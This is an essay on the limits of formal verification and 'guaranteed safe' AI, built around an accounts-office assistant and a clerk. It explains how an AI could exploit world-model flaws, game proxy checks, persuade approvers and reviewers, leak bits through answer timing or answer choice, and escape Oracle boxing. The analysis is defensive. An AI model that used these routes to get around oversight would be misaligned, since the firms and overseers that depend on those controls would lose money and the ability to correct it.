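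A missing variable is harder to correct. Suppose the firm builds a world model in which the clerk checks 99% of new suppliers, a figure it measured over a year. One Monday the assistant mentions that the purchasing manager now checks new suppliers too, and from Tuesday the clerk checks only 20% of them. The world model has entries for suppliers, amounts and dates, but none for what the staff believe. It describes the office identically on both days, although the clerk behaves differently. Write α(w) for the world model's description of the real state w. A variable is missing if there are two real states w₁ and w₂ such that:

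α(w₁) = α(w₂), but what can happen next differs between w₁ and w₂

There is no entry anyone could correct to fix this. The engineer can keep the world model accurate by having it assume only that the clerk checks between 20% and 99% of suppliers, but this makes the theorem much weaker.

A rule can also differ from what its author meant. The manager who asked for the paying rule wanted the assistant to pay the firm's bills, but the rule doesn't require a bill. It allows the assistant to send Smith Ltd £900 that the firm doesn't owe, even if every record is correct and no variable is missing. The engineer can add a condition that the firm holds an unpaid invoice from that supplier for that amount, once somebody notices it's needed.

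| Error | What a repair needs | How the firm might find out |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A corrected record | Smith Ltd complains that nobody has paid it |
| Missing variable | A new entry in the world model and a way to measure it | The clerk stops behaving as predicted |
| Wrong rule | A decision about what the firm wants | Somebody thinks of a bad payment that the rule allows |

Moon and Varshney list three ways a verified sandbox can fail in use. The proof that the program matches its description may fail, an effect may bypass the verified interface, or the policy may not capture what its writers intended. Dafny detects only the failed proof. The policy is part of the trusted base.

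### How quickly does a small error add up?

Some errors in a world model are rare enough to treat as a probability. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple limit on the damage from such errors. It applies when the engineer has proved that a rule holds for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step.

Let Gᵢ mean that the world model is right about step i. The derivation needs the error rate to stay at or below ε however long the model has been right so far:

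P(Gᵢ | G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability that the world model is right about all n steps is the product of n such terms, so it is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the world model is right about every step, the proof applies to what really happened, and the rule holds. Therefore:

P(the rule holds for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Error rate per step (ε) | Limit for 1,000 steps | Limit for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
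| 0.001 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% |

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the firm can count on only a 37% chance that the rule has held after 1,000 steps. The true chance may be much higher, because many errors do no harm. For example, the world model might be wrong about the day an invoice arrives without anyone losing money. To meet Dalrymple's sample limit of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, the firm would need an ε of about 1 in 10 million.

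The 37% limit depends on the condition about being right so far. Suppose the firm's bank will change its software on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely, and the world model will be wrong on that day. Taken separately, each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, but an error at some point is certain, so the 37% limit doesn't apply. If the firm knows only the separate daily chances, the best limit it can prove is 1 − nε. Over 1,000 days, this is 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but zero when ε is one in a thousand.

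Errors at different steps can also share a cause. If a single doubtful assumption makes the world model wrong about every step or about none, the chance of an error anywhere in the run is no larger than the chance of an error at one step.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI system for a fixed period and then verifying it again or shutting it down. With ε at 0.001, the limit for a ten-step period is 99%. But a hundred such periods in a row bring it back to 37%, unless somebody finds and corrects errors between periods or can reverse the harm.

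*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the framework's authors, describes a design that relies on reversing harm. A capable controller runs the system, and a simpler one serves as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could return the system to safety if it took over in the next step or two, not that the capable controller is always safe.

The firm could do something similar by holding each payment for a day so that the clerk could cancel it. This would help if the firm discovered a false fact overnight, but not if it learned about the fraudster only when Smith Ltd complained a month later.

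### When the agent looks for the flaw

The formula treats ε as a fixed number, but the error rate depends on which actions the agent chooses. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 possible actions and the world model is wrong about one of them, perhaps because the bank's software misreads one payment reference and sends the money to the wrong account.

An agent that chooses actions at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the flaw at each step, and about a 9.5% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 steps. An agent that knows about the flaw and wants to use it will hit it on the first step. An agent that doesn't know about the flaw but tries every action once will find it within 10,000 steps.

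Let q(a) be the probability that the agent chooses action a, and let W be the set of actions about which the world model is wrong. Then the error rate for a step is:

ε = the sum of q(a) over all actions a in W

This is 0.0001 for the random agent and 1 for the agent that seeks the flaw, although both have the same world model.

The firm could combine proof with measurement by measuring ε as how often its world model fails with the present assistant. That failure rate depends on the assistant's habits, so the guarantee would cover only agents that choose in a similar way. To cover every agent, the firm would need a W with no harmful actions in it.

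If the flawed reference made payments arrive sooner, an agent trying to pay suppliers quickly might settle on it for that reason, without aiming to cause harm.

Flawed rules have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss it as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Engineers often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure. The measure may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it when a system works to satisfy the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

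Suppose the firm can't write a rule about whether the clerk has checked a supplier, so it requires her to tick a box marked "checked". As long as only colleagues ask her to add suppliers, she checks before ticking the box. An assistant whose task depends on the tick may find it easier to talk her into ticking the box than into making the phone call. Dafny could prove that every new supplier has a tick, and the proof would still be valid if the ticks no longer showed that she had checked.

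Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on tests of AI systems, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The argument applies equally to tests of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and tell designers to assume that conditions will change.

### A rule that forbids nothing

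A rule can also be empty. Suppose the firm wants two people to approve every foreign payment. The engineer creates a list called ForeignLog and writes:

for every payment x in ForeignLog: two people approved x

But the program records all payments in the ordinary log and never writes to ForeignLog. The rule is then true because ForeignLog is empty, and any other claim about every payment in it would be true too. Dafny accepts the proof, and the assistant can make foreign payments that nobody has approved.

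Moon and Varshney found an error of this kind in their own work in 2026. The AI models that wrote their specifications started from a template with fields for the effects the rules should cover, but it had no field for a sensitive effect in the document-lookup workflow. When the AI could read the program while writing the rules, it left the nearest field blank. With that field blank, the safety rule about it monitored nothing and was true in every state the program could reach.

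The specification had already passed three automatic checks:

1. Dafny had to be able to read it and find no type errors within 30 seconds.
2. A version of the proof with most of its content removed had to fail.
3. A version with a plausible mistake, added by an AI model, had to fail.

These checks are sensible, and the second is meant to catch proofs that would accept anything. They missed the empty rule because they tested the part of the proof about how the framework runs but didn't test whether each safety rule applied to anything.

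When the AI could not see the program, it used the template's field as a stand-in for the missing one, and the rule had real content. Moon and Varshney had hidden the program for another reason, to stop the AI from writing rules that merely redescribed what the program did. Their project shows that a proof, a proof checker and three further checks can all succeed while a safety rule does nothing, but four runs are too few to tell how common such empty rules are.

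They also propose checking that every safety rule applies to something in at least one state the program can reach. This would catch the empty ForeignLog, but not a program that recorded only one foreign payment in ten, because its log wouldn't be empty. The engineer would also have to prove that every foreign payment adds an entry to the log.

The assistant's payment rule avoids this problem because it applies to the payment event, not to a list the program is supposed to keep. A manager who can't read Dafny can still ask the engineer for an example, for each rule, of a request the sandbox would refuse because of it. If the engineer can't produce one, that rule may not block anything.

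### The case against proofs about the world

Tegmark and Omohundro call formal verification the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Andrew Dickson disputed claims of this kind in 2024 in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length.

Dickson cites the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard program would not fail because of bugs in its code. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have the same limits. At best, he writes, they will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

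To prove what an AI system will bring about, researchers need accurate rules for how the relevant part of the world behaves, detailed data about its present state, and a way to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson thinks they lack these things even for comparatively simple goals, such as a drone that never hurts anyone or a chatbot that never misinforms. He therefore sees even less hope of a guarantee against losing control of an advanced AI. He would find claims about rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable.

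A proof about fraud in the accounts office would need a theory of how clerks come to trust suppliers and a record of what this clerk believes today, and the firm has neither.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar conclusion as someone who builds verification tools. He maintained Hypothesis, a program that searches for inputs that break a piece of software, used by something like a million developers. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he separates four things:

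- the property that should always hold;
- the specification, which describes what the system does;
- the implementation, which does it;
- the reality that people care about.

Each gap between one level and the next is a substantial difficulty for formal methods. He thinks a world model and a verifier still leave a gap to reality, because somebody has to show that the world model matches the world. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

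He also doubts that anyone can verify the AI itself. Even a small AI model has a few billion internal numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers round these numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the running system.

Some researchers propose using AI to write verified software instead of letting a general AI act. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but doesn't think it can replace other safety work. He expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, and he points out that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

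Neither critic rejects formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds wants it used alongside other methods, but objects that some papers overstate what it can do.

### Can designers avoid the hard cases?

Omohundro replied to Dickson in online comments that engineers should build systems for which attackers "in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria." They can choose a design because its safety is easy to prove, instead of having to work out everything an existing complicated system might do.

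He also denies that a proof about a physical system requires a detailed simulation of it, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, its total energy E never changes. With m for the weight's mass, v for its speed, k for the stiffness of the spring and x for the distance from the resting point:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The term ½mv² can't be negative, so ½kx² can't exceed E. The weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it swings. This limit is an invariant, like those in the sandbox's proof, and it holds without predicting where the weight will be at any moment.

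This is a good answer for anything that engineers design. The firm only has to verify the small payment program it chose, not every one that anyone could write. The answer is weaker for the clerk, whom nobody designed. Omohundro wants society's "social mechanisms" to resist manipulation too, but no known quantity in a conversation stays fixed the way energy does. The terms "specified class" and "specified safety criteria" also allow for all the errors in this office. If the engineers specified the wrong criteria, the system could provably meet them and still be unsafe.

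Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected modelling and specification to stay hard until AI was so advanced that its help with them would come too late. The help with proofs has arrived quickly. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI could produce formally verified code with success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

These figures are about code, not models of the world, so they don't settle the rest of Dickson's argument. AI can now also write specifications, as it did for Moon and Varshney, but their empty rule appeared at the stage where Dickson expected trouble.

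### Are explicit assumptions enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues' main reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs are at least written down. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects world models but trusts tests, since testing also relies on future conditions resembling the tested ones. It is less persuasive against Hatfield-Dodds, because threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit and needs no formal proof. The proof adds a check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which matters most when the reasoning is long.

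They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans only if the world it acts in is predictable enough to model, so if AI is dangerous in this way, a good enough world model is possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because an agent can cheat the firm by finding one message that works on one clerk, while a verifier can rule out fraud only with a limit on how she would respond to every message. Even if an agent learns how to persuade her, people might not be able to extract that knowledge and audit it.

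*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and possibly more.

The defence applies this to DNA synthesis, where Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A checker could reject any virus with a protein that might let it into human cells, without having to predict the course of an illness. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a strict sandbox refuses some harmless requests.

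Another example in the defence is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation. The designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs, and the robot played well enough to beat some human opponents. But even according to the defence, this simplified model has no certified limit on its error. The robot's success is evidence that rough models can be useful, which Dickson doesn't deny, but it isn't evidence that they can support a guarantee.

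The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the framework's plan is to monitor the system while it runs to find out when it isn't. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that informative models of this kind are feasible, and mistakenly adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The comment is still a useful reminder that the word "guaranteed" leaves out how much depends on the model.

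### Which objections reach the £1,000 limit?

Much of this argument is about claims far broader than the assistant's three rules. The table compares the paying rule with a guarantee that the firm loses no money to fraud.

| Objection | The assistant's payment limit | No losses to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model is too large to verify | Doesn't apply, because the proof allows any request | Applies if the proof relies on predicting the AI |
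| World models simplify reality | Applies only to the machine underneath | Applies to banks, suppliers and staff |
| Nobody has complete data about the present | Doesn't apply, because the rule refers only to the firm's own records | Applies to who owns each account and what the clerk believes |
| The rule may not say what its author meant | Applies | Applies |
| The real machine may differ from the one in the proof | Applies | Applies |

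Most of the objections don't undermine the payment limit, because it guarantees so little. It still holds when the fraudster takes over Smith Ltd's account, since it covers only what is on the list, not who receives the money. A person can also read the rule in a minute and look for bad payments it allows, which nobody could do with a complete world model of the office.

The objection about meaning still applies in full. A short rule is easier to check than a long one, but the missing condition about invoices shows that even a one-line rule can leave out something important. An agent that searches for gaps is also more likely to find them than one that acts at random.

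The critics and the defenders disagree less about the clerk than about drones or DNA. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as best suited to fields with solid scientific understanding. It describes the approach as less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless there are enough of them for their differences to average out. A supply chain with thousands of customers may have enough people, but an office with one clerk doesn't. The paper also doesn't present the approach as promising for making chatbots safe, because ordinary language is too open-ended to specify.

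Yet the same defence says the framework is intended for AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they might exploit human psychology. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

A sound model of the clerk is easy to write if it assumes she might do anything she has the power to do, but such a model allows every fraud she could be talked into. The firm can tighten it with limits that don't depend on her judgement. If the bank's software caps each of her approvals at £5,000 and accepts at most 20 a day, she can't approve more than £100,000 in a day, whatever the assistant writes to her. To get a tighter limit, the firm has to reduce her powers, restrict what the assistant can send her, or assume that she will see through a lie.

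## Can the channel to people be made narrow enough?

A deceived clerk who approved £100,000 in payments in one day might put a small firm out of business. The firm has four main ways to narrow the connection between the assistant and the people who act on its output.

| Design | Does the proof still hold if someone believes a lie? | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives only short answers from a fixed list | Yes, if every possible series of answers leads to a safe action | Explanations, and warnings about anything nobody asked about |
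| People accept only results that carry a machine-checked proof | Yes for the result, no for the specification behind it | Every task that nobody can specify exactly |
| The clerk's own powers are limited | Yes, until someone changes the limits | Speed in dealing with real suppliers |
| Two people must approve | No, it only makes a loss less likely | Staff time, and some honest requests |

### Twenty yes-or-no answers

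In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied an AI that only answers questions, which they called an Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite that work in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for the ways an Oracle might use its answers to gain more control, including bribery, blackmail and pretended kindness. They assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible output would lead to its release, and that it would choose that output if it could. Their "low-bandwidth" Oracle can therefore choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

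If the firm replaces the assistant's send action with one that can only answer yes or no, and the clerk may ask twenty questions, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible transcripts, whereas a message of 200 letters and spaces has about 10²⁸⁶ possible forms. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the twenty answers carry about as much information as four words, which leaves no room for an argument. This limit should make the assistant much less persuasive, since the AI models in Hackenburg's experiments lost their advantage over coached debaters when they had to write at a human's length and speed.

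But the clerk's question can contain everything the answer leaves out. If she asks "Is Brown Ltd a genuine supplier?", the assistant can cause the £900 loss with a one-bit answer.

The firm can get a proof if the clerk follows a written procedure. Let f(x) be the action that the procedure prescribes after the transcript x. The assistant can then bring about an action through her only if it is f(x) for one of the 1,048,576 transcripts, and the design is safe if:

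for every x: f(x) ∈ Safe

A computer could check a million cases quickly if the firm can define "safe" in terms of its records. A person spending a minute on each would need about two years without a break.

This condition greatly restricts what the clerk can ask. If adding Brown Ltd is unsafe, no transcript may lead her to add it, so she can't use the assistant's answers to decide whether to add it. She can use them only to choose between options the firm would accept anyway, such as which of two real suppliers to pay first. The proof also assumes that the clerk follows the procedure exactly, in which case a program could do her job.

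The limit has to cover all the questions the clerk ever asks, taken together, because 47 yes-or-no answers are enough to spell out the 14 digits of any British sort code and account number. The timing of an answer can also carry information. If the assistant can choose any second in a minute to reply, each yes-or-no answer has 120 possible forms, and twenty answers carry about 138 bits. The sandbox can stop the assistant from using timing this way by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

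### Answers that are safe only one at a time

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how a list of safe answers can fail. Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each Oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but together they choose from 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. The safety of a list L therefore doesn't imply the safety of L × L, the set of ordered pairs of messages from L.

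Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow a second Oracle only if the designers can judge and reward the first one's answer before they start the second. They also require each Oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, an Oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together let it escape.

That requirement concerns the AI's aims, and the firm has no way to prove that a trained model's aims are limited to its next answer. The proof of the assistant's paying rule was attractive mainly because it needs no assumption about aims. To keep a guarantee that holds for any AI, the firm has to check whole transcripts.

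### Predictions that come true because people read them

An answer can also influence events without being a lie. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on what an Oracle predicted. If a company would have made a profit of b with no prediction, and the Oracle publicly predicted o, the company made:

profit = 0.7b + 0.6o

If the Oracle predicts a profit of 6 for a company with b = 6, the profit is 7.8 and the prediction is wrong. If it predicts 10.5, the profit is 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 and the prediction is right. An Oracle that optimizes only for accuracy would therefore announce 10.5 and make it true. The assistant could do something similar by predicting that the firm will soon be buying from Brown Ltd.

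Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual" Oracle is meant to have no reason to do this. Occasionally an "erasure event" hides its answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the designers switch the Oracle off with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity being predicted, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². Since the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, the Oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer, which is 6 for this company.

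In the experiment, a small neural network trained in this way learned to predict the unread cases perfectly. It kept making errors in the cases that people read, because it was predicting what would have happened if they hadn't read them. That suits a firm that wants a warning about a problem it can still prevent, but not one that wants to know what will actually happen.

The firm would also have to arrange real erasures. To ask whether an invoice is false, the firm would need days when an auditor checks the invoice and nobody sees the assistant's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning.

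A counterfactual Oracle can give answers of any length, so it is more useful than one limited to yes or no. But the design removes only a motive for persuasion, and the model is still able to persuade. If training gave it some other aim, its answers could still mislead the clerk.

### Results that carry their own proof

The second option is to stop asking people to judge the assistant's output. Under ARIA's original plan, which it has since dropped, a "securely boxed" AI too dangerous to use directly would have produced solutions to particular tasks. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals says each solution would come with a proof that it was correct and unique according to the world model and the specification.

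Uniqueness matters because a choice between correct answers can carry a message. Suppose the firm asks the AI in what order to pay ten invoices, and any order satisfies the specification. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so the AI's choice can carry almost 22 bits, which is more than twenty yes-or-no answers. If the specification instead requires the order with the lowest late fees, with ties broken alphabetically, only one answer is correct and the AI has no choice to make.

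*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the proof checker reports only whether it received a correct proof and then discards the proof. The same method works for any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes".

For example, the clerk may want to know whether some of her 40 unpaid invoices add up to exactly £4,317.20. There are about a trillion possible selections. The assistant finds one, a program adds up the amounts, and if the total matches, the clerk sees only the word "yes". However cunning the assistant is, it can't produce a false "yes", but it can withhold a correct selection, so she can't treat silence as a "no".

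Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved facts to a library. Its training would cover mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the rest of the world, including how to influence people. They propose it as a fairly safe way to automate writing proofs. The library would still need some care, because the prover doesn't check names and comments, and the agent could use them to influence people who read the library.

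For tasks like these, a proof can replace the clerk's judgement, but only if somebody states the task exactly before the AI begins. The firm can specify a payment order or a sum, but the clerk needed help deciding whether Brown Ltd is genuine, which depends on facts that the firm's records don't contain.

### Who reviews the specification?

The boxed AI in ARIA's plan would have had no one to persuade, but separate AI helpers would have regularly advised people on the world model and the specification. According to Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the helpers would also propose corrections that make a model's data "consistent and plausible".

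In the accounts office, such a helper might notice that the account number on Smith Ltd's latest invoice differs from the one in the firm's records, and propose updating the records to make the data consistent. If a fraudster sent that invoice and the reviewer accepts the change, every later proof about payments to Smith Ltd will actually be about payments to the fraudster's account.

The reviewer is therefore a more valuable target than the clerk, because persuading the reviewer changes what counts as a correct result from then on, while persuading the clerk gets only one supplier onto the list. Dalrymple's limit on the helpers' ability and his audits of every change don't prove anything about what the reviewers will believe.

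The firm can narrow this channel as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could find cases in which two proposed specifications give different results. For example, the old rule might refuse a £180 payment that has no matching order, while the new one allows it. A program can confirm this, which gives the reviewer a checked fact instead of an argument. But the helper might show her ten harmless differences and leave out the one that matters, so it would be safer to have an ordinary program search for them.

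The goal in Ammann's 2026 thesis for the programme is for a small team of people to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents, using tools that direct their attention to where it is most needed. Nobody could read everything such agents produce, so some selection is unavoidable. But a fault in the selection tool could hide a bad rule from the whole team.

### Limits on what the clerk can do

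The third option leaves the assistant free to write anything and restricts what the clerk can do about it. The things a message could lead her to do, D, are always among the things she has permission to do, P(clerk), so:

if P(clerk) ⊆ Safe, then D ⊆ Safe

The proof needs no theory of persuasion, because it lets the clerk do anything she is permitted to do.

A realistic office can't make all her actions harmless, but it can make the total harm small. Suppose the firm takes away the clerk's power to approve larger payments and her own connection to the bank. She may add two suppliers a week. Until an outside accountant has confirmed a new supplier, the firm's software will pay it no more than £250 in total. The accountant visits every 13 weeks, so the most that unconfirmed suppliers can receive between visits is:

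2 × 13 × £250 = £6,500

The software can enforce this limit with running totals, and Dafny could check the proof that it does. The limit holds even if the clerk believes everything the assistant tells her, and it is far below £100,000 a day.

This protection also burdens honest suppliers. A real supplier of paper that invoices the firm for £900 gets £250 and may wait three months for the rest, and some suppliers will refuse those terms. The firm also can't add more than 26 new suppliers between visits, even if it needs more.

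The calculation has to include everyone who acts on what the clerk says. If she can ask a director to make an urgent transfer, the assistant can influence the director through her without writing to the director. Limiting what the clerk's software can do doesn't help if a colleague who acts on her requests has software with no such limit.

### Who can change the limits?

Whoever set the £250 limit can presumably raise it. If the manager can change it to £250,000, the assistant could get around it by persuading the manager, or by persuading the clerk to persuade the manager. The accountant can similarly remove a supplier's limit by confirming the supplier. Putting another person in charge of the manager's powers doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant might be able to persuade that person too.

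ARIA faced a version of this problem when it planned an organisation to develop the boxed AI. In its June 2025 call for proposals, it asked applicants how they would choose and replace the board, and how they would make features such as non-profit status "as far as possible, immutable". Dalrymple's thesis also called for groups of people affected by the technology to make the final decision on every new use or release. ARIA cancelled the award before anyone had to show that such an arrangement worked.

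The firm could make the limit impossible to change, for example by building it into hardware. No message from the agent could then get the limit raised, but nobody could correct it either, and even a simple rule can turn out to be wrong. A £250 limit, for instance, would soon be too low for a growing firm.

The firm could instead give the power to someone the assistant's words don't reach. The accountant could work only from public registers and her own phone calls. The firm could then prove noninterference, meaning that nothing on her screen depends on the assistant's text, but the proof wouldn't cover a conversation with the clerk over lunch.

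A delay is less of a burden. Suppose anyone may lower the limit at once, but an increase takes effect only after 30 days, and every director receives notice. A program can enforce the old limit for those 30 days, whatever anybody has come to believe. After that, the firm depends on somebody having noticed that the increase was a mistake. In Hackenburg's experiments, people's opinions largely drifted back after some months, so it might help to make the manager confirm the increase again at the end of the delay. But those participants had only one conversation, while the assistant can write to the office every day of the delay.

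### Two approvers

Many firms require two signatures on large payments. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the reasoning for doing the same with machines. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses.

In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, people gave in to the AI 65.4% of the time, and 30.4% of the time when a warden warned them. If two approvers had those rates and made independent mistakes, both would approve 0.654² = 43% of harmful requests without warnings and 0.304² = 9% with them.

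| | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Two approvers, independent mistakes | 43% | 9% |
| Two approvers who make the same mistakes | 65.4% | 30.4% |

Nobody in the study decided in pairs, so it can't show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that detects objects with both a camera and a laser scanner, which tend to fail in different conditions. But two approvers would read the same message from the assistant, so there is good reason to doubt that their errors would be independent.

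Let p(m) be the share of people that the message m would persuade, and suppose the two approvers read it and decide without talking to each other. The chance that both approve is the average of p(m)² over the messages the assistant sends, and:

average of p(m)² = (average of p(m))² + variance of p(m)

The first term on the right is the figure for independent mistakes. The variance can't be negative, so the true figure is at least that high, and it is higher whenever some messages are more persuasive than others. Suppose 32% of the assistant's messages would each convince 95% of people, and the rest would convince nobody. One approver would accept 0.32 × 0.95 = 30.4% of the requests. Two approvers would both accept 0.32 × 0.95² = 28.9%, so requiring a second signature barely reduces the share accepted.

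That example is extreme, but persuasiveness does seem to vary widely. When AI models played the targets in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the success rate ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models. An assistant that could recognise its best message would do even better. If it always sent one that convinces 95% of people, it would get past both approvers about 90% of the time.

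The approvers may also share a warden. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study rated their trust in their warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so if a shared warden misses a lie, both approvers may be reassured by the lack of a warning. If the second approver can see the first one's signature, she may assume the checking has been done.

Consulting more people has the same problem. *How to Avoid Debate* presents interactive proofs for calculations that draw on human judgement. In these proofs, a checker questions a more powerful system before accepting its result. One version requires that the result stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. That condition is reasonable for careless mistakes, which are scattered, but one persuasive lie could mislead most of the people consulted.

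Two approvers are more likely to make independent errors if they use different evidence. Suppose the clerk reads the assistant's message, while her colleague sees only the name "Brown Ltd" and looks the company up herself. If the clerk accepts 65.4% of false suppliers and the colleague accepts 5% of those that reach her, about 3.3% get through. Ten attempts would give the assistant a 28% chance of at least one success. A second approver also increases the number of honest suppliers refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of them, the two together would refuse 19%.

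With the £250 limit also in place, the firm loses at most £250 to each false supplier that gets through before the accountant's next visit. The second approver makes such losses rarer, but only the £250 limit can be proved.
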